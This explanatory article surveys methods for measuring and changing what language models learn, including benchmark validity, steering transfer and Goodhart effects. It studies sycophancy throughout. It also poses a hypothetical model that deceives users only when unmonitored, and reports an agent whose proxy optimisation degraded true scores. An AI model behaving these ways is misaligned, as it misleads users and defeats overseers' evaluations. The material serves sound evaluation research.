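# Generalisable measurements of what AI systems learn, and interventions that transfer across models and tasks

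## What is measured, what is changed, and what counts as transfer

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, get their behaviour from training. A developer chooses a large body of text, a learning procedure and a target to optimise, and the procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the output fits the target well. Developers don't write the resulting rules by hand and can't simply read them from the parameters afterwards. Researchers therefore test what a model has learned by setting it questions or examining the numbers it computes while it runs, and they try to change what they find by training the model further or altering those numbers directly. They develop most of these methods on one model and one set of tasks. A measurement generalises if it stays informative on other models and tasks, and an intervention transfers if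 it keeps its effect on them.

The question matters in practice because developers often replace their models and deploy them in settings that no test covered. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the 2026 research agenda of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, makes it one of three aims and calls for interventions that control "what AI systems learn (not just what they say)". Schmidt Sciences argues that current methods mostly improve behaviour in situations close to the training data, often superficially, and fail in new ones. Its accompanying call for proposals offers grants of up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to $5 million or more in another. The call lists benchmarks and tools without a credible validity argument among the common reasons applications fall short.

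### From an output to what drives it

Suppose a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks, and the model answers 5. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's belief at the expense of the truth. We can learn very little from the output alone, and *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses the same sum to show why. If the user believes the answer is 6 and the model answers 6, the model also agrees with the user, but genuinely.

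Checking whether the model answers 6 when nobody suggests an answer measures capability, which is what a system can do when it is set to do it. Whether it then sticks to 6 against a mistaken user depends on propensity, which is what it tends to do when several courses are open. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) counts sycophancy as a propensity and distinguishes the two formally, in that more capability never hurts performance, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. In the paper's example, a system chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious system and a reckless one both choose badly. Sycophancy can likewise be too weak, because a model that never gave way would also ignore users who were right.

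A learned driver is whatever a model acquired in training that produces a propensity. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the driver of sycophancy. They took questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly but wrongly when the user named a wrong option. They then copied internal values from the plain run into the other run, piece by piece, to see which pieces restored the right answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, a small set of attention heads (components that move information from one position in a text to another) carried the user's opinion to the end of the prompt several layers before the model settled on an answer. Switching those heads off removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy only slightly. When the user named no answer and only asked "Are you sure?", a different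 set of heads made the model abandon its correct answer by suppressing it, so the same behaviour had two drivers in one model.

Across models the same problem shows up in the scores. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, asked three models multiple-choice questions in six languages, first plainly and then with a follow-up that challenged the answer without proposing another. They sorted every trial by whether the first answer was right and whether the model changed it. For two of the models, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the shares of trials came out as follows:

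| First answer | After the challenge | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Kept | 24.5% | 40.8% |
| Right | Changed | 23.4% | 22.9% |
| Wrong | Changed | 41.2% | 26.9% |
| Wrong | Kept | 11.0% | 9.5% |

Llama abandoned about 49% of its right answers under pressure, and Qwen abandoned about 35%. The two models look equally sycophantic when abandoned right answers are counted as a share of all trials, because Llama had far fewer right answers to abandon. Llama's largest group is questions it got wrong before any pressure was applied. Pokharel and Agrawal suggest that such a model needs more competence, while a model that drops right answers needs more resistance to pressure. Changing an answer is not always a failure, since roughly 40 to 45% of the answers that were wrong at first and then changed became right.

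Two models can get the same score for different reasons, because training acts on outputs and many internal solutions produce the same outputs on the training data. Schmidt Sciences gives the example of a model that has learned to seek user approval instead of being helpful. Both goals lead to the same replies as long as the users in the training data are right, so a test has to include cases where the user is wrong and the replies would differ.

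### Ways to measure and ways to intervene

The most familiar measurement is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In a behavioural audit, investigators, or another model acting for them, hold open-ended conversations with a system or place it in staged situations to look for a behaviour such as flattery or lying. Both methods use only the system's outputs. Two other methods use activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer for a piece of text. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a reply is sycophantic, from those numbers. Researchers can also compare two models' representations by giving both models the same texts and checking how well their patterns of activations match.

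A probe that reads a model's internals may not measure the intended property. Sycophantic replies all agree with the user, so a sycophancy probe could score well by detecting only agreement. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training data that guard against this. In 29% of the examples labelled as candid, the user is right and the model honestly agrees, so a probe that detects only agreement misclassifies them.

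Interventions differ in how deep they reach. The shallowest is an instruction added to the prompt. Steering adds a vector, called the steering direction, to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its parameters. The effect of either lasts only while the instruction or vector is present. Fine-tuning changes the parameters through further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers can also intervene in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, by changing the data or training settings such as how much each step changes the parameters. A deeper intervention is not necessarily better. Fine-tuning a model on polite disagreement might alter what drives its sycophancy, or might only teach it to disagree in conversations that resemble the new data.

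### Construct validity and predictive validity

Researchers borrow their standards for tests largely from psychology. A construct is the property a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or honesty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score gives evidence for claims about the construct. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for the construct. In GSM8K, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct number.

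Predictive validity is the degree to which a test result predicts behaviour outside the test. A test can have it without measuring the property it is meant to measure. For example, a raw count of changed answers is a poor measure of sycophancy, for the reasons in the table above, but it might predict quite well how often users end up with a wrong answer, because ignorance and deference both lead to wrong answers.

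Evidence of either kind is patchy. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from major conferences up to 2024. Of the articles, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some evidence is also easy to overinterpret. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released test items for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to altruism, and had a language model rate each item without seeing its intended label. For 83% of items, the rating came within one level of the label at both ends of the scale range. This result supports the labels but, as Romero and colleagues note, does not estimate the propensity of any AI system.

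Schmidt Sciences also requires that a test remain informative once developers optimise against it. A sycophancy benchmark can lose its value when its questions, or close copies of them, enter the training data.

### The axes of transfer

"New" can mean several things, and a tool can meet each of them separately.

| Axis | What changes | In the sycophancy example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New items | Other questions of the same kind | A fresh set of multiple-choice questions |
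| New tasks | The form or content of the work | Free-form answers, or comments on a user's essay |
| New contexts | The situation around the task | Agent work, where the model uses tools over many steps and the mistake sits in its instructions |
| New languages | The language of the exchange | Japanese in place of English |
| Other model families | Developer, training data, architecture | Qwen in place of Llama |
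| Larger scale | Number of parameters, amount of training | 70 billion parameters in place of 8 billion |
| Later training | Further training after the tool was built | The next update of the same model |

Evidence that a finding transfers along one axis is not evidence that it transfers along another. Chen and colleagues found mostly the same heads on multiple-choice questions and free-form trivia (eight of the top ten), but different heads after a small change in what the user said, from naming an answer to asking "Are you sure?" Language can matter as much. On TruthfulQA, Qwen abandoned 64% of its right answers in English and 10% in Japanese, although it was more accurate in English. Pokharel and Agrawal used only 100 questions per language, which leaves wide margins of error, but hardly wide enough to explain that gap. Someone who tested Qwen only in Japanese would have concluded that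 it rarely abandons right answers.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies steering vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful to what determined its answer. On Gemma-3 12B, a Google model, the vectors' effect carried over between different kinds of hint and between datasets. On Qwen-3.5 9B, steering had no effect, so there was no effect to transfer.

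### Three claims that pass for one

Researchers may use "transfers" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a finding recurs when someone reruns the method on another model. Chen and colleagues repeated their whole search on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B and again found that the user's opinion arrives early and the answer later, though the work was spread across more heads in those models. This is good evidence of a common mechanism, but it does not identify which heads to switch off in a fourth model.

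A stronger claim is that a method works elsewhere after retuning. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) applied the same steering directions in ordinary chat and in agent work. The direction for Llama-3.1-8B needed about a fifth more strength in agent work than in chat to reach half of its full effect on refusals, while the one for Qwen2.5-7B needed over a third less. The directions still worked, but keeping the chat setting would have steered Llama too weakly and Qwen too strongly.

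The strongest claim of transfer is that a finished tool works unchanged on other models or tasks. Prompts are the simplest way to test this, because any model can be given the same words. Pokharel and Agrawal tried an instruction to translate the question into English, reason in English and answer in the original language. It reduced the rate at which models abandoned right answers by 16 to 34 percentage points in all three models they tested. Rewording the challenge so that it concerned a third person had less consistent effects. On their second question set, which covers exam subjects, the rewording lowered the rate by 11 points in Qwen, raised it by 14 in Llama and did not change it in GPT-5.4 mini.

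Internal tools are harder to transfer because each model has its own internal coordinates. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) translate a direction from a source model into a target model through a linear map fitted on both models' activations for the same prompts. The translated direction needs no labelled examples from the target, but they fit a new map for every pair of models and set the steering strength separately for each target, so only the direction counts as "unchanged", not the whole procedure. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that four directions for reasoning behaviours, tested at nine steering strengths, had no consistent effect when transferred to a second model of comparable scale.

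### Recovery

To say how well a carried tool works, Armstrong and colleagues compare it with the tool that the target model would have had anyway. They call the result recovery:

recovery = (effect with carried tool − effect with no tool) / (effect with target's own tool − effect with no tool)

For example, a model under pressure from a mistaken user keeps its right answer 10% of the time without intervention. A steering direction built in that same model raises the figure to 60%, and a direction transferred from another model raises it to 37%. The transferred direction therefore achieves 54% of the gain from the model's own direction (27 points out of 50). On this scale, 0% means the transferred direction did nothing, 100% means it did as well as the model's own, and a value above 100% means it did better.

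Armstrong and colleagues tested a direction that makes models refuse requests. Recovery averaged 54% with a map built from ordinary questions. Adding a few harmful and harmless requests to the map's data raised recovery to 102%, both within and across model families. With a map built from school mathematics alone, recovery fell to 2%. Random directions recovered at most 1%. Without this control, a high figure could simply mean that any push of the same size changes the model's behaviour.

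The ratio hides the size of the effect, since 54% of a 50-point gain is 27 points but 54% of a 4-point gain is about two. It also becomes unstable when the native tool barely works, because the denominator is close to zero. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) leaves those cells of its results blank for this reason. The ratio can also depend on steering strength. Pinto studied a related ratio, the effect in agent work divided by the effect in chat, and found that for Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the strength. In all five cases where he could compute the ratio properly, it was below 1 at some strengths and above 1 at others. The same caution applies to Armstrong and colleagues, who measure recovery at a single strength for each target. However, they also plot refusals over a range of strengths and find that the carried direction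 follows the native one along the curve when the map includes the added requests.

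## What theory says about when a measurement or a change should transfer

Armstrong and colleagues' refusal direction worked fully in new models with one map and hardly at all with another. Theories of measurement and causation are meant to predict which result to expect. The simplest example to start with is the thermometer, which works on tea, sea water and engine oil although nobody designed it for each of them. *The Pragmascope Idea*, an essay on instruments for detecting the concepts an AI system has learned, explains that this is possible because, when two objects touch, the one with the higher reading cools and the other warms, almost whatever the objects are. The essay describes an imaginary physics in which heat flows from red objects to blue ones, from blue to green and from green to red. No thermometer could work there, because red would have to be hotter than blue, blue hotter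 than green, and green hotter than red. An instrument generalises because many systems share a regularity, or invariant, so anyone who wants such an instrument for AI has to find the invariant first.

The essay proposes the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learning systems come to rely on the same compact summaries of the world, and that people would recognise these as concepts. In the discussion below the essay, its author reports mixed early results. In a simple image classifier, a handful of misclassified or barely correct images dominated the outcome and hid the predicted pattern. In a rougher test, two image generators produced nearly the same picture, and the main ways it could vary matched between them. One commenter objected that information shared by two networks need not be in a form that anyone can read out.

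Historically, scientists developed thermometers and the theory of heat together, rather than finding the invariant first. *Inventing Temperature* (Chang, 2004) explains that they needed a theory of heat to justify a thermometer, but also needed thermometer readings to justify the theory. They escaped this circle by iteration, using crude instruments to support a rough theory and then using the theory to improve the instruments. AI researchers can presumably do the same, provided they state a theory that the readings could correct.

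### Response curves in place of averages

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmark scores to a crude measurement of temperature. Someone with no theory of heat dips eight indicators into a cup of tea, including marked tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and people's hands. Five respond, so the person reports the tea's temperature as "62.5%". Hotter tea would set off more indicators, but the figure depends on which indicators were available and has no meaning for anything hotter than the range they cover. A score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark has the same defects.

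Voudouris and colleagues treat capabilities and propensities as dispositions, properties defined by what would happen under given conditions. A glass is fragile because it would break if struck, and an engineer measures its fragility by finding the force that breaks it. For an AI system, the quantity to measure is a function:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is a behaviour, π stands for features of the situation and θ for properties of the system. The investigator keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how the probability of v changes. For a capability, the relevant features are demands, such as the number of steps in a calculation. For a propensity, they are incentives and cues, such as how urgent the user's need appears or whether the prompt hints at monitoring.

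Two invented models show what an average loses:

| Steps in the problem | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 95% | 65% |
| 4 | 90% | 62% |
| 6 | 40% | 58% |
| 8 | 15% | 55% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |

A benchmark with equal numbers of tasks of each length gives the two models the same score. But B would succeed more than three times as often as A on a new eight-step task, and A would do far better on two-step tasks. The same problem arises when measuring propensities. Suppose one model deceives users in 10% of conversations regardless of monitoring, and another does so in 20% of unmonitored conversations but never when it detects monitoring. A test with equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored conversations gives both models a rate of 10%, which is a poor guide to how either will behave in use.

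A response curve supports a prediction for a new task once someone has placed that task on the demand scale. It may also cover tasks too dangerous to run, much as engineers estimate a material's strength from loads that don't break it. Both uses require researchers to choose features that actually affect the behaviour and to define them independently of the system's results. Otherwise "difficult" only means "what this system gets wrong". Voudouris and colleagues make this criticism of item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability together from a grid of right and wrong answers. When researchers fit such a model without a theory of the tasks, adding or removing other systems changes the ability estimate for a system that has not changed.

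They also concede that nobody yet has a mature theory of which features matter. This limits extrapolation more than their engineering comparison suggests. Model A collapses between four and six steps, and B's curve up to eight steps does not rule out a similar collapse at ten.

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in the position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that even a plain average rests on a theory of capability, because it treats all questions as equally informative and errors as random. Language models violate the second assumption, because small changes in wording shift their answers systematically. Jo and Wilson therefore model a score as ability plus a phrasing effect plus random error. Most benchmarks give each question only one phrasing, so a score of 70% could reflect an ability of 70% with neutral wording or an ability of 60% with wording that adds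 ten points. More questions in the same style would not distinguish the two. The evaluator has to assume that phrasing effects average out to zero, or vary the phrasing to check whether they do.

### What the evidence can identify

A quantity is identifiable when the evidence and stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to apply the same rigour to claims about a model's internals. Researchers would state the estimand (the exact quantity they want to estimate), the class of interventions that defines it, and the equivalence class (the set of explanations that fit the data equally well).

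For a steering direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests, the estimand might be the change in refusal rate when a researcher adds the vector at one layer and one strength, for a stated kind of prompt. The intervention class is then the addition of multiples of that vector at that layer. The equivalence class could be large: the vector might stand for harmfulness, for refusal itself or for a cautious tone, and each would fit the results. Joshi and colleagues sort the possible claims by the kind of evidence behind them:

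| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer produces refusal |
| Changing the activations changes the refusal rate | The change works under the tested conditions | This is the model's only refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals) |
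| On one jailbroken prompt, a given change would have caused refusal | A claim about that prompt | A claim about other prompts |

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. The annotators inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely, so the figure probably reflects wording more than false findings.

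Before extending a claim, a researcher has to narrow the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well, by testing cases where they predict different results. Joshi and colleagues compare this to distinguishing a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one. The two look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a sycophancy test needs users who are wrong, and a test that separates harmfulness from refusal needs harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

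*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives this kind of check a general form. Suppose a simple account of a network contains a variable for "the request is harmful". The experimenter sets that variable, and the part of the network that supposedly carries it, to the values they would have on a different input. If the account is faithful, its output and the network's output should change in the same way. A match supports the account for the tested inputs, but extending it to other inputs remains an assumption.

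Some interpretability researchers think these requirements are too strict. They would choose tools by their success on well-chosen proxy tasks, whatever the internal explanation. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which the tool would succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal. In practice the two camps disagree less than it seems, because both need tests on new data. Identifiability mainly helps researchers choose that data.

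### Moving a causal result to a new population

Statisticians have worked out precise conditions for one kind of transfer. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, consider a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, the answer is a reweighted average:

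P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over ages z

The star marks New York, and do(x) means that the experimenter assigns treatment x instead of observing who takes it. Suppose the treatment raises the cure rate by 10 percentage points in younger people and 30 in older people. If 30% of people in Los Angeles are older, the average effect there is 16 points. If 60% of people in New York are older, the average effect there is 22 points, which we can calculate without repeating the trial.

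Now suppose the trial recorded language skill instead of age. Skill correlates with age but doesn't affect how people respond. If New Yorkers acquire the skill at a younger age and the two cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it by skill would make it wrong. If the age distributions differ, the unchanged result is wrong. The recorded data can look identical in both situations, so the correct formula depends on knowing why the populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim record that knowledge in a selection diagram, a causal graph with a mark on every mechanism that may differ between the populations. They show that an effect is transportable if it can be rewritten so that every part affected by a marked mechanism can be estimated from observation alone in the new population.

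A developer could apply this to steering one model in new contexts by measuring the effect separately in short chats and in long agent tasks, then weighting the results by how often each occurs in use. This method fails if length, like language skill, is only a proxy for what changes the effect. Moving to another model is harder, since any internal mechanism might differ. If the diagram marks every mechanism as possibly different, nothing can be transferred from the original experiment, so someone who expects a direction to work in a second model needs evidence of what the two models share. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question whether such criteria can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will affect.

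### Which regularities extend, and why chains of them break

Causal transport covers only some of the steps from a benchmark to a decision. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) takes up an older and broader problem from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a made-up predicate that means green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The same observations support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but these imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. A regularity is projectible when we are justified in extending it to new cases, and its fit to past observations is not enough to justify that.

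Benchmarks raise the same problem without any odd predicates. A model that passes a legal test may be good at "legal reasoning" or only at "answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied". Both descriptions predict the same result on every test item, so adding more items of the same kind can't show which is correct. They lead to different predictions about a lawyer's request that requires finding current law.

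Going from a benchmark to a decision usually takes several such inferences, and Reynolds shows that each can be sound while the combined argument fails. In his example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the text, and lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in drafts from a product built on it. These figures don't show that the reviewed memos are reliable, because neither study examined omissions. If the product fails to find a controlling case in 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the gap, a fifth of the memos are defective even though both figures are true. In a similar real case, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases, but Reynolds cites a preregistered evaluation that later found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

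A chain of measurements can also fail when each one connects to the next. Suppose two systems each draft memos for the same 1,000 requests. The weaker system makes 180 errors, mostly invented citations, and reviewers catch 171. The stronger makes 20 errors, mostly omissions, and reviewers catch 9. Reviewers have caught 90% of all errors, so an analyst would expect two of the stronger system's errors to survive. Eleven survive, compared with nine from the weaker system. The benchmark predicted draft errors correctly, and the 90% catch rate was correct for the two systems combined, but reviewers caught 95% of the weaker system's errors and only 45% of the stronger system's.

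An analyst can notice this only if the original study kept the details. Reynolds cites a dataset in which irrelevant text was added to benchmark questions, across 32 pairings of models and benchmarks. The median change in the average score was under one percentage point, but in the median pairing, individual items moved by nearly seven points on average. The averages alone would have suggested stability. For a single workflow, Reynolds often prefers to skip the chain and test the finished memos directly, which supports that use but doesn't settle the benchmark's broader claim.

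### Selecting on an imperfect measure

In the cases so far, the measure stayed the same while the task or system changed. Developers also use measures to choose among models, and this selection makes a measure a weaker guide to quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) writes the score as M = G + ξ, where M is the score, G is the true quality and ξ is the error.

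Suppose that true quality varies across many candidate models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the test adds independent error with a standard deviation of 7.5, both following the normal bell curve. Score and quality then correlate at 0.8. A developer keeps the top tenth by score:

| Models kept | Average score above the mean | Average quality above the mean | Correlation of score and quality among them |
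| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Top 10% | 21.9 points | 14.0 points | 0.48 |
| Top 1% | 33.3 points | 21.3 points | 0.38 |

High scorers are partly good and partly lucky. Selection also narrows the range of scores, so luck accounts for more of the ranking among the models selected. The developer still gains, since stricter selection raises quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign. They prove that for normal distributions, the correlation between score and quality falls towards zero while expected quality keeps growing, provided that quality varies more than the error. The developer can also easily correct for luck here by counting only 64% of a model's lead over the average, which is the share that is real.

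High scores are a worse guide to quality when errors are occasionally enormous, for example because a few models have found a way to exploit the scoring rule. Extreme scores then come mainly from extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that with sufficiently heavy-tailed errors, score and quality can become negatively correlated among the top-scoring models. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly distinguishes ordinary regression to the mean from selection that goes outside the range where score and quality were correlated, and this second problem appears with little warning.

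Both patterns appear in *The Little Scientist* (2026), where AI agents developed methods for finding patterns in DNA. The agents optimised a small proxy test, and the researchers later scored the results on a fuller benchmark. In one run, the full score rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 as the agent continued to optimise the proxy. The researchers also selected the attempt with the best proxy score from increasingly large pools of independent attempts. As the pool grew, the full score of the selected attempt fell when the pool contained some pathological attempts, but rose and levelled off when it contained none.

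Acting directly on the measure is even riskier. Pearl and Bareinboim describe how drug makers, after learning that cholesterol predicts heart disease, look for substances that lower cholesterol. The original relation between cholesterol and heart disease may not hold in people who take those substances. By the same logic, a probe that detects deception in ordinary models may no longer be useful in a model trained not to trigger it.

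### Constructs without a fixed definition

All of these accounts assume there is something definite to measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) denies this for artificial general intelligence. The same system can count as generally intelligent under one working definition and not under another, so more evidence of its capability will not settle whether it is generally intelligent. The same objection applies to constructs such as honesty. If one benchmark counts misleading omissions as dishonest and another counts only false statements, they can rank two models in opposite orders even though neither benchmark contains a mistake.

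Measurement theorists answer that this is normal in a science. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that many established scales rest on consensus rather than ground truth, and argues that scales for cognitive capabilities could in principle do the same. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes how researchers can do this in practice by turning a loose background concept into an explicit definition for a stated purpose, then validating the test against that definition. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that what counts as a capability therefore depends partly on which measuring operations and scales researchers choose.

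Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defines a construct by its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations to tasks and other constructs. On a strict causal view, by contrast, a test of reasoning is valid only if reasoning exists inside the model and causes the scores, which is hard to show for language models. In the network from a leading theory of human abilities, for example, reasoning covers tasks such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and correlates with working memory. Freiesleben suggests starting from that human network, because people will read the word "reasoning" in its human sense, and revising it if models' abilities turn out to be organised differently.

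This reply works better for some constructs than for others. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, on measures in medicine, observes that the meaning of temperature can be standardised, unlike that of quality of life. The number of reasoning steps a model can manage looks more like temperature, and honesty or helpfulness more like quality of life. Agreeing on a definition also doesn't make a score predictive. A committee could define the tea's temperature as the share of eight indicators that respond, but the number would still be useless for predictions about the next cup.

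### What only data can settle

Theory gives exact conditions for transfer in a few narrow cases, including linear maps between two models' activations and some training settings that change predictably with model size. Elsewhere, it mostly identifies the facts that transfer depends on. No argument can establish which task features make problems hard for language models, whether two models trained by different companies refuse requests through the same mechanism, or how often a benchmark's errors are large enough to mislead a developer who picks the top-scoring model.

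Freiesleben's proposal is among the easiest to check, because researchers can give the same models hundreds of tests, which would be impractical with people. If reasoning is one capability in language models, models that do well on one reasoning test should tend to do well on others, and scores on reasoning tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else.

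## Whether benchmarks of the same concept agree across many models

Freiesleben's prediction about reasoning tests combines two standard checks from psychology. Convergent validity is the degree to which tests of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity is the degree to which a test agrees less with tests of other constructs. Agreement means correlation across test-takers, so two tests of the same construct should rank models similarly.

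Two tests can also agree merely because they ask questions in the same way. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske therefore proposed measuring every trait with every method and setting out all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Here is an invented one for four tests taken by many models:

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Reasoning, written | Honesty, multiple choice |
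| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning, written | 0.70 | | |
| Honesty, multiple choice | 0.65 | 0.35 | |
| Honesty, written | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The two reasoning tests correlate at 0.70 despite their different formats, more than either correlates with an honesty test. The two honesty tests correlate at only 0.30 with each other, but the multiple-choice one correlates at 0.65 with the multiple-choice reasoning test, so it probably ranks models more by skill at multiple-choice questions than by honesty.

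Only 35.2% of the 445 benchmark articles reviewed by Bean and colleagues compared their benchmark with others of similar phenomena. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they measured. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, as is typical for "harmlessness", and 61.2% described a composite of several abilities. Reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that two of them coded, so these percentages are approximate.

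The choice of items is also a problem. In 12.3% of cases, all the items came from readily available data. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

### One ability or two

Comparing overall scores discards the pattern of individual answers, which item response theory uses. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives the probability that a model answers an item correctly:

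P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. A model with an ability of 1.5 has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%, of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0.5. For an item of difficulty 1.5, the probability is 50%.

A single θ is a strong assumption, because a model with a higher θ must have a better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that this is also true of the two-parameter version, in which some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do. The paper therefore adds a term for how well a particular model suits a particular item. Without this term, the theory can't represent two models when one is better at algebra and the other at geometry.

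Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used the one-parameter model to test whether two benchmarks measure the same thing. They pooled the answers to both benchmarks, hid 20% of them, and fitted the model to the rest twice, once with a single ability θ for each AI model and once with a separate θ for each AI model on each benchmark. They then compared how well the two versions predicted the hidden answers, using AUC, the chance that a prediction method scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). If separate abilities add almost nothing to the AUC, one ability describes both benchmarks about as well as two.

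However, a gain does not prove that there are two abilities. The one-parameter model assumes that all items separate models equally sharply, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) rejected that assumption on all eight safety benchmarks it examined. If two benchmarks differ in sharpness, separate values of θ can partly make up for the difference, even if a single ability drives both.

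### The 56-benchmark study

Desai and colleagues ran 53 chat models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. Benchmark authors describe their aims in different words, so they collected short phrases from the original papers, grouped similar ones, and assigned a concept to each group. For example, "safety discrimination capabilities" and "content safety dataset" both became safety detection. They used categories from HELM, an established collection of benchmarks, where these existed. They ended up with four capability concepts and seven safety concepts.

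Eight benchmarks were then excluded. On four of them, the best model scored too close to the median model for the ranking to mean much. The other four ranked models by how well they followed an answer format. One of these, bAbI, has a prompt that tells models to reply with a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 sampled items is a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 models failed all 52. Of the 48 remaining benchmarks, 37 had answers that could be marked right or wrong, which the item-level test requires.

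Capability benchmarks with the same assigned concept agreed far better than safety benchmarks did, with an average rank correlation 0.29 higher. But apart from summarisation, they agreed just as well with benchmarks of other capability concepts. The item-level results show the same pattern:

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
| --- | --- |
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
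| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two safety benchmarks of one concept | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark depended on separate abilities slightly less than two reasoning benchmarks did. The reasoning and knowledge columns of a leaderboard may therefore rank models in much the same order.

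A correlation between reasoning and knowledge scores doesn't show that the two are the same thing inside a model. The open models in the study range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general ability from the scores, and suggest doing so in future work. Their set-up may also have blurred the difference between reasoning and knowledge, because they allowed only five tokens (words or pieces of words) for a multiple-choice answer. Most models therefore had no room to write out any working on problems from a law-school admission test.

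Many pairs of safety benchmarks assigned the same concept, whether refusal, safety detection or bias, had correlations near or below zero. This could mean that some of the tests are bad, or that the concept has several parts that need not correlate. Doctors calculate a newborn's Apgar score, for example, by adding up five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, that need not correlate with one another. Bias may be a similar composite, with stereotypes and loan decisions among its parts. Desai and colleagues accept this possibility and do not treat weak correlations as evidence that a benchmark is poorly constructed.

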